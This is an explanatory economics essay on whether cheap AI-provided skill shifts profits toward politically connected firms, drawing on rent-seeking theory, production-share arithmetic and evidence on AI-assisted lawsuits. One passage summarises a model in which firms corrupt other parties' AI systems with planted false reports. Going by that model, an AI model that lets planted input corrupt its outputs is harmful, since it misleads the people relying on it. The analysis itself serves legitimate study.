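# Rent-seeking and political capture when AI makes productive skill cheap

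## Rents, rent-seeking and what AI has made cheap

Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to obtain a rent, especially through government, instead of producing something new. Economists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly through tariffs, import licences and regulated industries. Artificial intelligence gives them a new reason to study it, because AI systems now do much of the analysis, coding and planning that firms used to compete on, for any firm that pays for them. If those skills stop setting firms apart, profit may go to whoever has something AI cannot copy, such as access to officials.

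Suppose two firms want the same permit to dig gravel from a county's only good riverbank site. The first firm used to win such permits because its engineers wrote better applications and its managers ran cheaper pits. Now both firms use the same AI analysts, and their applications have equally careful drainage plans and nearly identical cost estimates. The firms may still differ in other ways. One may own the land next to the site, borrow more cheaply, have a name the neighbours trust, or employ the permit officer's former boss. Political ties are only one of these advantages, and much of the disagreement about AI and rent-seeking is over how much they matter compared with the others.

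### The terms

In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. It usually arises because something is scarce or protected from competition. If the gravel pit earns $10 million a year and the same trucks, crew and capital would earn $6 million at an ordinary site, the extra $4 million is rent. Hiring a lobbyist to win the permit is rent-seeking, while buying a better rock crusher is ordinary investment.

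Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case that no fixed rule settles. A permit officer has plenty of it when asked to weigh "the public interest", but none when required to accept the highest bid. A political connection is a tie between a firm and an official or party through employment, ownership, family, friendship or donations. For example, the gravel firm's finance director might be the county commissioner's sister-in-law. The tie helps the firm only to the extent that it brings political access, meaning a favourable hearing or decision that rivals cannot get on the same terms. A public body is captured when it regularly serves the interest it is meant to regulate. A permit office that turns away every newcomer for twenty years because the existing pit owners want it to is captured, but a single suspicious permit does not amount to capture.

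### Why a free transfer can be expensive

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopolies do, and their estimates were very small. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) reprints two for the United States, 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. They were small because economists counted only what customers lose when a monopolist's higher price makes them stop buying. Customers who keep buying pay more, but economists treated that extra money as a transfer to the monopolist, not a loss to society.

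Gordon Tullock's answer, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), was to look at what people spend to get the transfer. His later illustration is a firm that earns almost nothing under competition, would earn $100 if its rivals left the industry, and can drive them out for $99. It pays the $99. Its books then show a profit of $1, and a statistician who looks for monopoly in the profit figures finds next to nothing. Theft works the same way. A stolen watch still tells the time, so on the old accounting nobody but the owner has lost anything; yet the thief has spent his nights on burglary instead of paid work, and the householder has bought locks. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971) Tullock carried the argument over to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. (The 1967 paper had trouble finding a home. One of its three rejections came in a letter signed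 by George Stigler, who thought the ideas already well known.)

So the waste is the effort itself, including lawyers' hours, trips, office space and clever people's time, all of which had other uses. The two gravel firms might each spend a million dollars courting the county, and the loser's million buys nothing even for the loser. How much of a prize's value rivals use up in competing for it depends on the rules of the contest. Economists try to work out the amount with contest models, in which each rival's chance of winning rises with its share of the total effort.

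Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, a study of countries that capped imports and handed out licences for them. She described three ways of handing out the licences. Where firms got licences in proportion to their factory capacity, they built capacity and left it idle. Where importers got licences in proportion to what they applied for, too many small firms entered the trade. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, paid bribes, and hired officials' relatives, or the officials themselves when they retired. Only the third system rewards connections, but all three waste resources, so taking away officials' discretion does not by itself end the waste.

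Krueger argues that bribes waste resources, even though they look like pure transfers. If government posts pay well once bribes are included, people spend years getting the credentials for them or stay unemployed while they wait for one.

Her model shows how large the bill can get. Workers can farm, or they can distribute imports, which the licence cap makes artificially lucrative. People leave the farms to chase licences until the average income among all the chasers, winners and losers together, falls to the farm wage:

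$$A' = \frac{p_D M}{L_D + L_R}$$

Here $A'$ is the farm wage, $p_D M$ the total earnings from distributing imports, $L_D$ the number of people who actually distribute and $L_R$ the number who chase licences and fail. Put in some invented numbers. Ten distributors earn 200 a day between them, and a farm worker earns 10. The rent is 100, the amount by which the distributors out-earn farmers. People keep joining until 200 divided by everyone in the chase equals 10, which happens at twenty people. Ten of the twenty produce nothing, and the farms lose 10 × 10 = 100 a day. The waste equals the rent exactly. (If farm wages rise as workers leave, the rent somewhat overstates the loss.)

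Krueger estimated that rents were 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, mostly from import licences, and that rents from import licences alone were about 15 percent of national product in Turkey in 1968. She called both estimates rough, and the Turkish one rests on a guess about wholesalers' normal markup. The rents can be counted entirely as waste only if people compete openly for the licences. If one family holds them all by right, nobody wastes effort trying to get them. Krueger recognised that a government that closes the competition saves resources but openly plays favourites. Because waste and favouritism can move in opposite directions, anyone forecasting that AI will increase "rent-seeking" ought to specify which of them they mean.

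In Krueger's account, firms compete for licences under an existing system. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), asked who wanted such a system. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Industries tend to seek barriers to entry rather than cash, he explained, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. When he wrote, for example, the American airline regulator had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways ran long hauls, on which trucks competed weakly.

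The theory holds up less well as a universal law. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture", commonly associated with the article, never appears in it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket cites the article's most famous sentence as the prime example of overclaiming. Sam Peltzman's restatement, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), keeps the central insight without treating it as absolute. American drug-approval rules may well protect patients, but they also impose costs on small innovators that large companies bear easily. Stigler's own figures also complicate the idea that big firms buy favours. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received licences worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

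### Where clever people go

Baumol (1990) argued in *Entrepreneurship* that the supply of ambitious, inventive people varies less between societies than the use they make of their talents, and that the rewards on offer largely determine that use, including whether they pursue rents. In ancient Rome, a man of standing could grow rich from land, moneylending or public office without disgrace, while former slaves largely ran trade and industry. Cicero, by reputation an honest governor, returned from his province with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times his own estimate of the cost of a year of luxury. Baumol presented such cases as illustrations rather than proof.

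Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, turned the idea into a growth model. General intelligence and energy are useful in many careers, so the ablest people choose the one in which a small edge in ability earns the most. If they run firms, they improve technology and others copy the improvements. If they become rent-seekers, the economy loses in three ways: they employ workers who could have been producing, they take income from the firms that do produce, and the best potential innovator among them doesn't improve technology. In the model, the third loss permanently lowers growth.

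Their evidence is suggestive but thin. Across 91 countries, a ten-percentage-point higher share of college students in engineering was associated with annual growth about 0.5 percentage points faster between 1970 and 1985. The same difference in the share studying law was associated with growth about 0.3 points slower, though this result could easily be chance. Once they controlled for investment, schooling and political stability, the engineering effect disappeared in the full sample. In the 55 countries with larger student populations, the law effect became stronger and the engineering effect stayed positive but uncertain. Law enrolment is also a crude measure of rent-seeking, since some lawyers enforce the contracts that producers depend on.

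The role of relative pay carries over to AI. If AI reduces what a gifted engineer adds to a firm but not what a gifted fixer adds, the theory predicts more fixers. If AI also does the fixer's job, that prediction no longer follows.

### How cheap skill had become by late 2026

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

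Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. For the gravel firms, last year's best AI analyst is nearly free but this year's still costs a significant amount, so a rich firm can keep some lead by always buying the newest model.

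The tasks AI can complete have also grown longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for the best public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software work.

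The change is further along inside the AI companies. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that the company's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. However, the share of code Claude writes is a poor guide to how much it contributes to progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure progress directly, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the result as a possible doubling of the speed of progress. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

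Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller decline than 13-fold. Across about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers, prices adjusted for quality fell by roughly half in a year. Prices per completed task stopped falling, because newer models process far more text to reach an answer. Part of the gap between the studies probably arises because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks posted prices across the market. The choice of benchmarks also matters a great deal. For the argument about rents, though, whether the price is low matters less than whether everyone faces the same price. If both gravel firms can hire the same analyst on the same terms, neither gains an advantage over the other, even if the fee is high.

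Judgment is a bigger obstacle than price. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In November 2026, Epoch AI ran six models through tasks from its own daily work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A month earlier, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the other 2 percent. The national accounts show little effect from AI so far, and the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

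The skills that have become cheap are mostly those whose results people can check, such as code that runs, sums that add up, or a drainage plan that meets a published standard. But a good manager may still be better than a bad one at deciding which permit is worth having.

### Two claims that travel together

The gains from cheaper skill go to the politically connected only if five conditions hold. First, rivals must all get the cheap skill. Second, customers must not get the savings through competition, as they would if gravel came from fifty pits instead of one. Third, something must stay scarce, and it must be something government hands out, unlike the land next door or computer chips. Fourth, the official must have discretion, since a plain auction would send most of the rent to the county treasury. Fifth, the connected firm must keep what it wins, unlike Tullock's monopolist, who kept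 one dollar in a hundred.

A variant of Murphy and colleagues' model shows how much follows from the first claim alone. It fixes the number of firms in an industry, so able people must bid for the limited places running them, and the owners of those places collect part of the gains. If every bidder were equally able, as cheap AI might make them, the bidders would earn only what they could earn elsewhere and the owners would take all the rest. The model doesn't require the scarce place to be political, so it could equally be a licence, a riverbank or a data centre.

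No study has tested every step from cheaper AI to larger gains for politically connected firms. Economists have tested individual steps, often with data from long before AI. Neither AI price data nor evidence that connected firms earned more in some earlier decade is enough to show that these firms gain from AI or that it will widen their lead.

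## First view: political access becomes the scarce input

A gravel company needs people who know how to dig and a permit before it can sell gravel. AI has made the know-how cheap but has done little to increase the supply of permits. On the first view of where AI's returns will go, this difference is enough to shift profit towards firms with political access.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the observation that nearly everything firms make takes skill, and much of it also takes permission, such as a building permit, a drug approval, a bank charter or a government contract. AI increases the supply of skill, but permission still comes from officials with legal authority and limited time. A county commission with time for six applications a month hears six, whether ten firms apply or a hundred. Officials can't check every claim they hear, so they rely on people they trust,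 and trust takes years to build. AI may even make trust more important, since officials can learn little about an applicant from a well-written application once every applicant has one. As more good projects compete for the same few approvals, each approval becomes worth more. A firm with money to spare then spends it on someone who can get it a hearing rather than on another engineer, whose work would only add to the good plans already awaiting a decision.

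AI can also help the commission hear more cases by reading applications and drafting rulings, but this does not ease the shortage of authority to decide them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* describes "moral limits" to automation, meaning tasks that might need a person because they call for moral judgment. Deciding whether a riverbank should become a pit is arguably one of them. Even if it is not, the commissioners' votes count because a statute gives them force, and making an AI adviser more capable does not give it a vote.

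### The arithmetic

Economists have a standard way to write down production from two inputs that partly replace each other:

$$Y = \left[aS^r + (1-a)A^r\right]^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $S$ is skill, $A$ is access, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The number $r$ sets the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-r)$, which is the usual measure of how easily one input can replace the other. When this elasticity is below one, making one input more abundant raises the other's share of income.

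To get the shares, suppose each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For access that is $(1-a)A^{r-1}Y^{1-r}$. Multiply by the amount of access, divide by total output, and the share of income going to access is

$$\frac{(1-a)A^r}{aS^r + (1-a)A^r}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and both $A$ and $S$ equal to 1, output is 1 and access earns 20 percent of it. Suppose AI then raises skill to 10 while access stays at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, $r$ is −1, so the skill term shrinks to 0.08 and access earns 0.2/0.28, or about 71 percent. If the elasticity is 2, $r$ is 0.5, so the skill term grows to about 2.53 and access earns only about 7 percent. The table adds two other elasticities and the incomes used to calculate the shares.

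| | Output | Share of access | Income of access | Income of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After AI, elasticity 0.3 | 1.98 | 98% | 1.94 | 0.04 |
| After AI, elasticity 0.5 | 3.57 | 71% | 2.55 | 1.02 |
| After AI, elasticity 1 | 6.31 | 20% | 1.26 | 5.05 |
| After AI, elasticity 2 | 7.45 | 7% | 0.55 | 6.91 |

The gravel firm on the riverbank is a low-elasticity case. Even the best drainage plan can't replace the permit, so a firm with ten times the skill could design ten pits but still dig only one. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 5 while access stays at 1, even with unlimited skill. A high-elasticity firm can use its skill to avoid needing the permit. It might work out how to crush demolition rubble into usable gravel in a yard it already owns. Better engineering then replaces permission, and the county commissioner's friendship is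 worth little by comparison.

But the income from access rises in every row, even the last, where it goes from 0.20 to 0.55. More skill makes access more valuable whenever the two work together. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that the price of access will rise, but whether access takes most of the gains depends entirely on the elasticity. If lobbyists' fees double after AI arrives, that won't show that access has become the main source of profit, because fees would also double at an elasticity of 2.

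### What economists say about bottlenecks

The idea that the scarcest input limits total output is much older than AI. Economists often call it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Jones and Tonetti build a growth model on it in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). In their model, production requires many essential tasks, and total output can't exceed the output of the lagging task, even if the output of every other task is infinite. Their formula for income shares is the same as the one above, with machines and workers in place of skill and access.

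They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, citing a survey of earlier estimates that supports a mean of 0.3 and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Those studies measure how easily machines replace workers across whole industries, so there is no good reason to apply 0.3 to the gravel example, where it would give access 98 percent of income. The first view depends on how easily productive skill replaces political access, which nobody seems to have estimated.

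Jones and Tonetti also point out that their 0.3 holds only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed. When firms can move tasks from workers to machines, the elasticity between the two is higher. Something similar probably applies to permits. The gravel firm needs the riverbank this year, but given five years it can redesign its product, move to another county or buy a pit that already has a licence. If so, access should earn more in the first years of cheap AI than later.

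The best historical evidence that an input's share of income can fall as it becomes cheaper comes from computers. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti report that payments to computers rose from about 3.7 percent of American business income to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent. The fall is what an elasticity below one predicts. But the earlier rise suggests that the pattern can take decades to appear, and that AI itself may take a growing share for a while. The figures also don't show who gained the share that computers lost. It could have gone to programmers, landlords or shareholders as easily as to firms with political connections.

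In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that bottlenecks are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns, and he names talented people as the scarce input. He observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. This is close to the opposite of the first view, which assumes that talent has become cheap. Other writers identify other bottlenecks. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks cut staff in favour of automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store, which suggests that human attention may be what customers pay for. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) points to grid connections and gas turbines. The closest this literature comes to politics is a remark in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or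 two at least* (2026) that organisational and political change can also be a limiting factor.

The same post reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by just 19 percent. When a bottleneck is severe, whoever controls it gets a large share of a small gain. In the table, access likewise earns less at an elasticity of 0.3 than at 0.5, because so little extra is produced. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI companies' enormous ones to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. If the optimists are right that firms will find ways round them, permit holders will earn less too.

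In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study the bottleneck inside a single job. In their model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so a flaw in one lowers the value of the others. If a project has five tasks, each done to 90 percent of perfection, the result is 59 percent of what it could be, and perfecting the fifth task would add about 6.6 percentage points. Once machines do the other four perfectly, perfecting the fifth adds 10 points. The worker also has a fixed amount of time, and puts the hours that machines free up into the remaining tasks.

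This describes well how money and effort might shift towards politics in the case of the gravel firm. The owner no longer spends afternoons checking cost estimates and can go to every commission meeting, but so can the rival's owner. The result is least secure when a machine might take over the last task as well. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that the effect on pay is then harder to predict, since the worker contributes more but the employer has an alternative.

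An input can be a bottleneck without receiving most of the income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) quotes a formal definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if either output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task does too, or the value of one more unit of the task grows without limit. Access meets this definition in the example at an elasticity of 0.5, because output stops at 5 without more of it. It also does at an elasticity of 2, because one more hearing keeps gaining value as skill grows, even though the share of income going to access falls towards zero.

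### Favouritism and the World Bank

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is mostly hopeful about AI in poorer countries, but its sixth chapter, *AI's Political Impact*, describes how the opportunity could be wasted. The chapter argues that governments control valuable resources and have often handed them out by political favour instead of competition. Capital, workers and public money then go to connected firms ahead of more productive ones. Over time the favoured firms crowd out better rivals, and the largest gains from AI could go to people who already hold power.

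The chapter's example is Indonesia's temporary national data centre. Investigators found that a few officials had rigged the tender to favour one company in exchange for kickbacks, at an estimated cost to the state of 140.8 billion rupiah. The authorities held the officials to account, and the chapter presents the case as a warning of what could become routine where checks fail. The case shows officials exercising discretion over an AI-era contract, but it doesn't show that the bidders had become equally skilled, or that connections mattered more than they would have in a tender for a road.

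The wider evidence is older, and none of it concerns a period when AI had made skill cheap. On past favouritism, the chapter cites Raymond Fisman's 2001 study of the value of political connections, Mara Faccio's 2006 work on connected firms, and a study of corporations in colonial and independent Egypt. It also claims that research from several countries finds that connected firms survive longer and that industries full of them grow more slowly, but it cites only one paper for this, on Italian firms.

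The chapter's argument requires only that AI create new things worth having, such as data-centre contracts, which governments then hand out. It doesn't depend on skill becoming cheap. In much of the chapter, the firms hold the scarce input and the government is the one seeking access. Officials may have to rely on AI companies to explain the technology they are meant to regulate, and a company's unspoken threat to leave the country is credible because switching suppliers is expensive.

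The World Bank also finds that AI works best where institutions are strong, schools are good and power is reliable, and that its effects on growth will come slowly elsewhere. This is a problem for the first view, because the countries where political connections are most valuable to a firm may well be those where AI increases productive skill least.

### Keeping rivals out

Permission can be valuable without giving either gravel firm an edge. Suppose the county adopts a rule that any pit within set limits on noise and drainage gets a permit. Cheap AI then helps both firms comply, and neither can profit from knowing the commissioner. Or suppose firms need a local lobbyist to get a hearing, and the lobbyist will work for any client. Both firms can hire the lobbyist, who raises the fee until most of their gain is gone. The formula assigns a share of income to access, but that share might go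 to a firm, a lobbyist, a corrupt official or the county treasury.

Access is most exclusive where those in power decide who may compete for favours. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, argues that in such a system of "political capitalism" barriers keep outsiders from competing for rents, so rivals may use up less of the rent fighting over it. An insider there could keep far more of the rent than Tullock's monopolist did. The first view therefore fits a closed political system much better than one where any firm with money can hire a former official.

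### Whether permissions multiply

The example held access at 1 while skill grew tenfold. If officials respond to the queue by doubling approvals, then at an elasticity of 0.5 each unit of access earns about 40 percent less than it did with the supply fixed, and access's share drops from 71 to 56 percent. If approvals also grow tenfold, the share returns to its original 20 percent.

When demand for favourable decisions rises, governments do sometimes issue more of them, because they want the investment. *AI's Political Impact* reports that India has offered foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators a tax holiday until 2047, and that Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity. It warns of a race to the bottom in which countries undercut one another. Favourable decisions are hardly scarce for a company that can build in any of these countries.

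Local permission can be another matter. In the United States at least 48 data-centre projects, worth more than $156 billion, met with blocks or delays amid local opposition in 2025, by a count the chapter cites. Opposition also stopped a Meta data centre in the Netherlands in 2022 and, for a time, a Google one in Luxembourg. These cases support the claim that permission doesn't grow with demand. They fit less well with the claim that connected firms will get it, since Meta and Google can afford all the lobbyists they want and the neighbours still stopped them. (By 2026 the Luxembourg project was moving again.)

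So the supply of permission seems to be most fixed for things that must be in a particular place, like a hospital or a gravel pit, and least fixed for investments that can cross a border.

### How much of the economy needs permission

If permits matter only in a few trades, political access can be very profitable there and still capture little of AI's total gain. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that they matter nearly everywhere, in a March 2023 post arguing that AI wouldn't cause unemployment. His reason, quoted by BusinessNow.mt, was that AI "is already illegal for most of the economy". The post, quoted at length in Wood From Eden's *Everybody wants a piece of Marc Andreessen*, used a chart of price changes in a dozen sectors. Andreessen had been dividing the economy into fast and slow sectors since at least 2017, according to Fortune's March 2023 report on the post. Software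 raises efficiency and prices fall in the fast sectors, while prices climb and productivity hardly moves in health care, education, construction, government and the care of children and the elderly. Andreessen said these slow sectors would "eat the economy" if left alone.

This is the low-elasticity case applied to a whole country. People can't replace a hospital stay with a television, so as televisions get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to hospitals. Wood From Eden comes closer to rent-seeking when it concludes that the more productive the technology sector becomes, the more people will prefer plundering it to making something themselves.

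Andreessen's word "illegal" was too strong as a forecast. By 2026 the World Bank had reported that AI was speeding up medical screening and helping teachers prepare lessons, both in sectors he had counted as slow. High prices are also poor evidence of political protection. Childcare, for example, would be expensive even without licensing, because it takes up an adult's day.

A more basic problem with using Andreessen's argument to support the first view is that if the law keeps AI out of hospitals, skill in hospitals doesn't become abundant, and the hospitals profit from being shielded from AI. The first view applies only where AI is allowed to do the work but an official still decides who may sell it. Drug development might be such a sector, if AI designs the molecules and a regulator must still approve each one. Construction might be another, but much of retail, advertising and office software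 doesn't fit.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about very fast growth, suggests that even if regulation keeps large pockets of the economy unautomated, automating everything else could still produce a massive one-time gain in output. How much of that gain would go to permit-holders depends on whether customers can do without what the regulated sectors sell.

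### Has anyone modelled the whole claim?

No published model appears to combine cheap skill, limited permission and exclusive connections. Jones and Tonetti's model includes bottlenecks but not politics. Later versions of *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, may include regulations that restrict the automation of certain occupations. Several writers make related arguments. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing and capital has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The economist Paul Krugman speculates that an existing American oligarchy will steer AI in destructive directions. In all three, the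 danger starts from concentrated capital or wealth, whereas the first view would apply even to two small gravel firms with the same software.

*AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) has the title closest to this topic and contains a formal model, but its rents come from information. In each period, AI increases market transparency by a fixed amount, $\gamma$, while firms reduce it by planting false reports or corrupting other people's AI systems. Each unit of that effort reduces transparency by $\delta$, so transparency is stable only when average rent-seeking effort equals $\gamma/\delta$. The more AI increases transparency, the more effort firms therefore put into reducing it in the long run. This result follows from requiring the two effects to balance, and it involves no officials, permits or limit on how many firms can take part. A model of the first view would also need a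 stock of approvals, a rule for how officials increase that stock as demand grows, and an estimate of how far skill can substitute for approvals.

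## Second view: AI wears political rents away

Complicated rules, like friends on the commission, can keep newcomers out of the gravel county. Suppose the permit manual runs to 300 pages and only two law firms understand it. Both work for the existing pit owners, who have spent years asking the county to make it longer. On the second view, AI removes this barrier. A newcomer can use software to read the manual in minutes, the two law firms lose their fees, and soon nobody earns enough from the manual to pay to defend it.

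### Why protections pile up

This view starts from the work of the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson described the free-rider problem in lobbying, in which people who would gain from a campaign gain whether or not they help pay for it. Small groups overcome this problem more easily. If an import limit would bring five steel makers $10 million each and cost ten million steel users $6 each, every steel maker has a good reason to contribute to a campaign for it. Hardly any of the users will give up an afternoon to fight it, even though together they lose more than the steel makers gain. Large groups can organise too, but they usually need something to sell to their members. The Illinois Farm Bureau, for example, offered farmers cheap car insurance, and its lobbying was a by-product of that business.

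*The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) extended the argument to how lobbies accumulate over time. As David Henderson explains in a biography of Olson for Econlib, an economics website, tyre makers see the steel makers' lobbying succeed and form a lobby of their own. Each new protection does a little harm and few are ever removed, so growth slows. Olson inferred that countries where dictatorship or occupation had destroyed the lobbies should grow quickly once stable order returned, and he pointed to Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

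Both countries were also rebuilding from ruins, which produces fast growth with or without lobbies. Sweden kept its lobbies and still grew well. Olson replied that Swedish unions and employers' groups were so broad that narrow favours would have hurt their members. That may be right, but a theory is hard to test if its defenders can call a lobby "broad" after seeing the growth figures.

### The German tax adviser

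Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers*, an April 2026 essay by Max Molden, presents AI as a possible peaceful substitute for Olson's wars. Its example is German tax law, which is so complex that people pay advisers to deal with it. Those fees give the advisers a reason to oppose simpler taxes and the money to do it. If AI can handle the tax code for a fraction of the price, the advisers lose the fees that fund their lobbying. Parliament can then simplify the code without a well-funded opponent.

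The advisers' recent lobbying fits this account only in part. When the government proposed to loosen the rules on who may give paid tax help, the profession did resist competition. BStBK's *Stellungnahme der Bundessteuerberaterkammer zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2026), a submission from the federal chamber of tax advisers, opposed letting bookkeepers set up charts of accounts, the lists of headings under which a business records its money. But there is also a public-interest case for protecting the profession. The Bundesrat (2026), the upper house, called advisers' independence essential to orderly tax enforcement.

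But the chamber has also asked for simpler taxes. BStBK (2026) objected to ending flat-rate allowances for the cost of charging electric cars, because working out actual costs would mean a lot of extra work for everyone involved. Advisers could have billed for that work. That year it also called for less bureaucracy and for letting tax advisers audit sustainability reports, which current plans reserve for auditors. On this evidence, the profession cares more about who may do the work than about keeping it complicated.

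### Cheap compliance for small firms

Rules often cost a small firm more per sale than a large one, because much of the cost is fixed. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a firm that needs some kind of legal work $q$ times a year. It can pay an outsider $p_o$ each time, or do the work itself for $c$ each time plus a fixed yearly cost $F$ for staff who know the rules. Doing it in-house pays once

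$$q \ge \frac{F}{p_o - c}$$

Suppose an outside lawyer charges $1,000 per filing, while a firm that handles its own filings spends $90,000 a year on staff plus $100 per filing. Hiring staff then makes financial sense only for firms with at least 100 filings a year. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $9,000, the threshold falls to 10. If outside lawyers also use AI and cut their price to $190, the threshold returns to 100. A gravel firm with ten filings a year would then still hire an outside lawyer, but its annual bill would fall from $10,000 to $1,900. In either case, the big pit owner's legal department gives it less of an advantage.

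So far the change is hard to find among companies. In 2024, 29.0 percent of American lawyers in private employment worked outside the legal-services industry, compared with 28.7 percent in 2019. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI still fails too often on long legal tasks. In an October 2026 test, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

AI can also take over tasks that require patience. *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class*, a blog post by the programmer geohot, argues that cable companies and insurers profit by wearing customers out, since an hour of a customer's time is worth more than an hour of a call centre's. Software that can wait on hold removes that advantage. The post is about private companies, but a permit office that rejects forms for trivial reasons wears applicants out in much the same way.

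### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best measurements so far come from American federal courts, where people may sue without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues model that choice too. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60 percent of the time. Someone acting alone wins 20 percent of the time and puts in drafting work worth $4,000, which AI reduces to $1,000. Each person picks whatever has the highest expected payoff:

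| Value of the claim | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | Drop it | Drop it |
| $5,000 to about $16,700 | Drop it | Sue alone |
| About $16,700 to $22,500 | Hire a lawyer | Sue alone |
| Over $22,500 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

These figures are invented, but they show how lawsuits filed without lawyers can multiply while lawyers lose little business, because many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have dropped their claims.

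That is roughly what has happened. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases in which someone represented themselves stayed near 11 percent for two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The share rose in areas where the main job is to write a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, but hardly changed in patents or securities fraud. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, which flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that people without lawyers filed about 55 percent more suits per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while suits filed by lawyers fell by only 3 percent.

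Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's data can't prove AI caused the rise, though Shah and Levy make no causal claim. Zhang and colleagues get a little closer to showing causation by comparing prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots, with everyone else. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among everyone else than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier trend. Something other than AI could still have affected one group and not the other, but the timing, the types of case and the detector results all point to AI.

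People who get into court with AI's help may still lose, though. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose style looked machine-written and compared them with other complaints by people without lawyers. The flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often, and courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. AI may have encouraged people with weak cases to sue, so the difference doesn't show that AI made any given case worse. Similarly, a newcomer in the gravel county might submit a well-written application and still lose.

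The extra paperwork also has to be handled by people with limited time. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers generated 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in a year, and that company lawyers find these opponents costly. If permit officers respond to a similar increase by first reading applications from people they know, making paperwork easier to produce will help the well connected.

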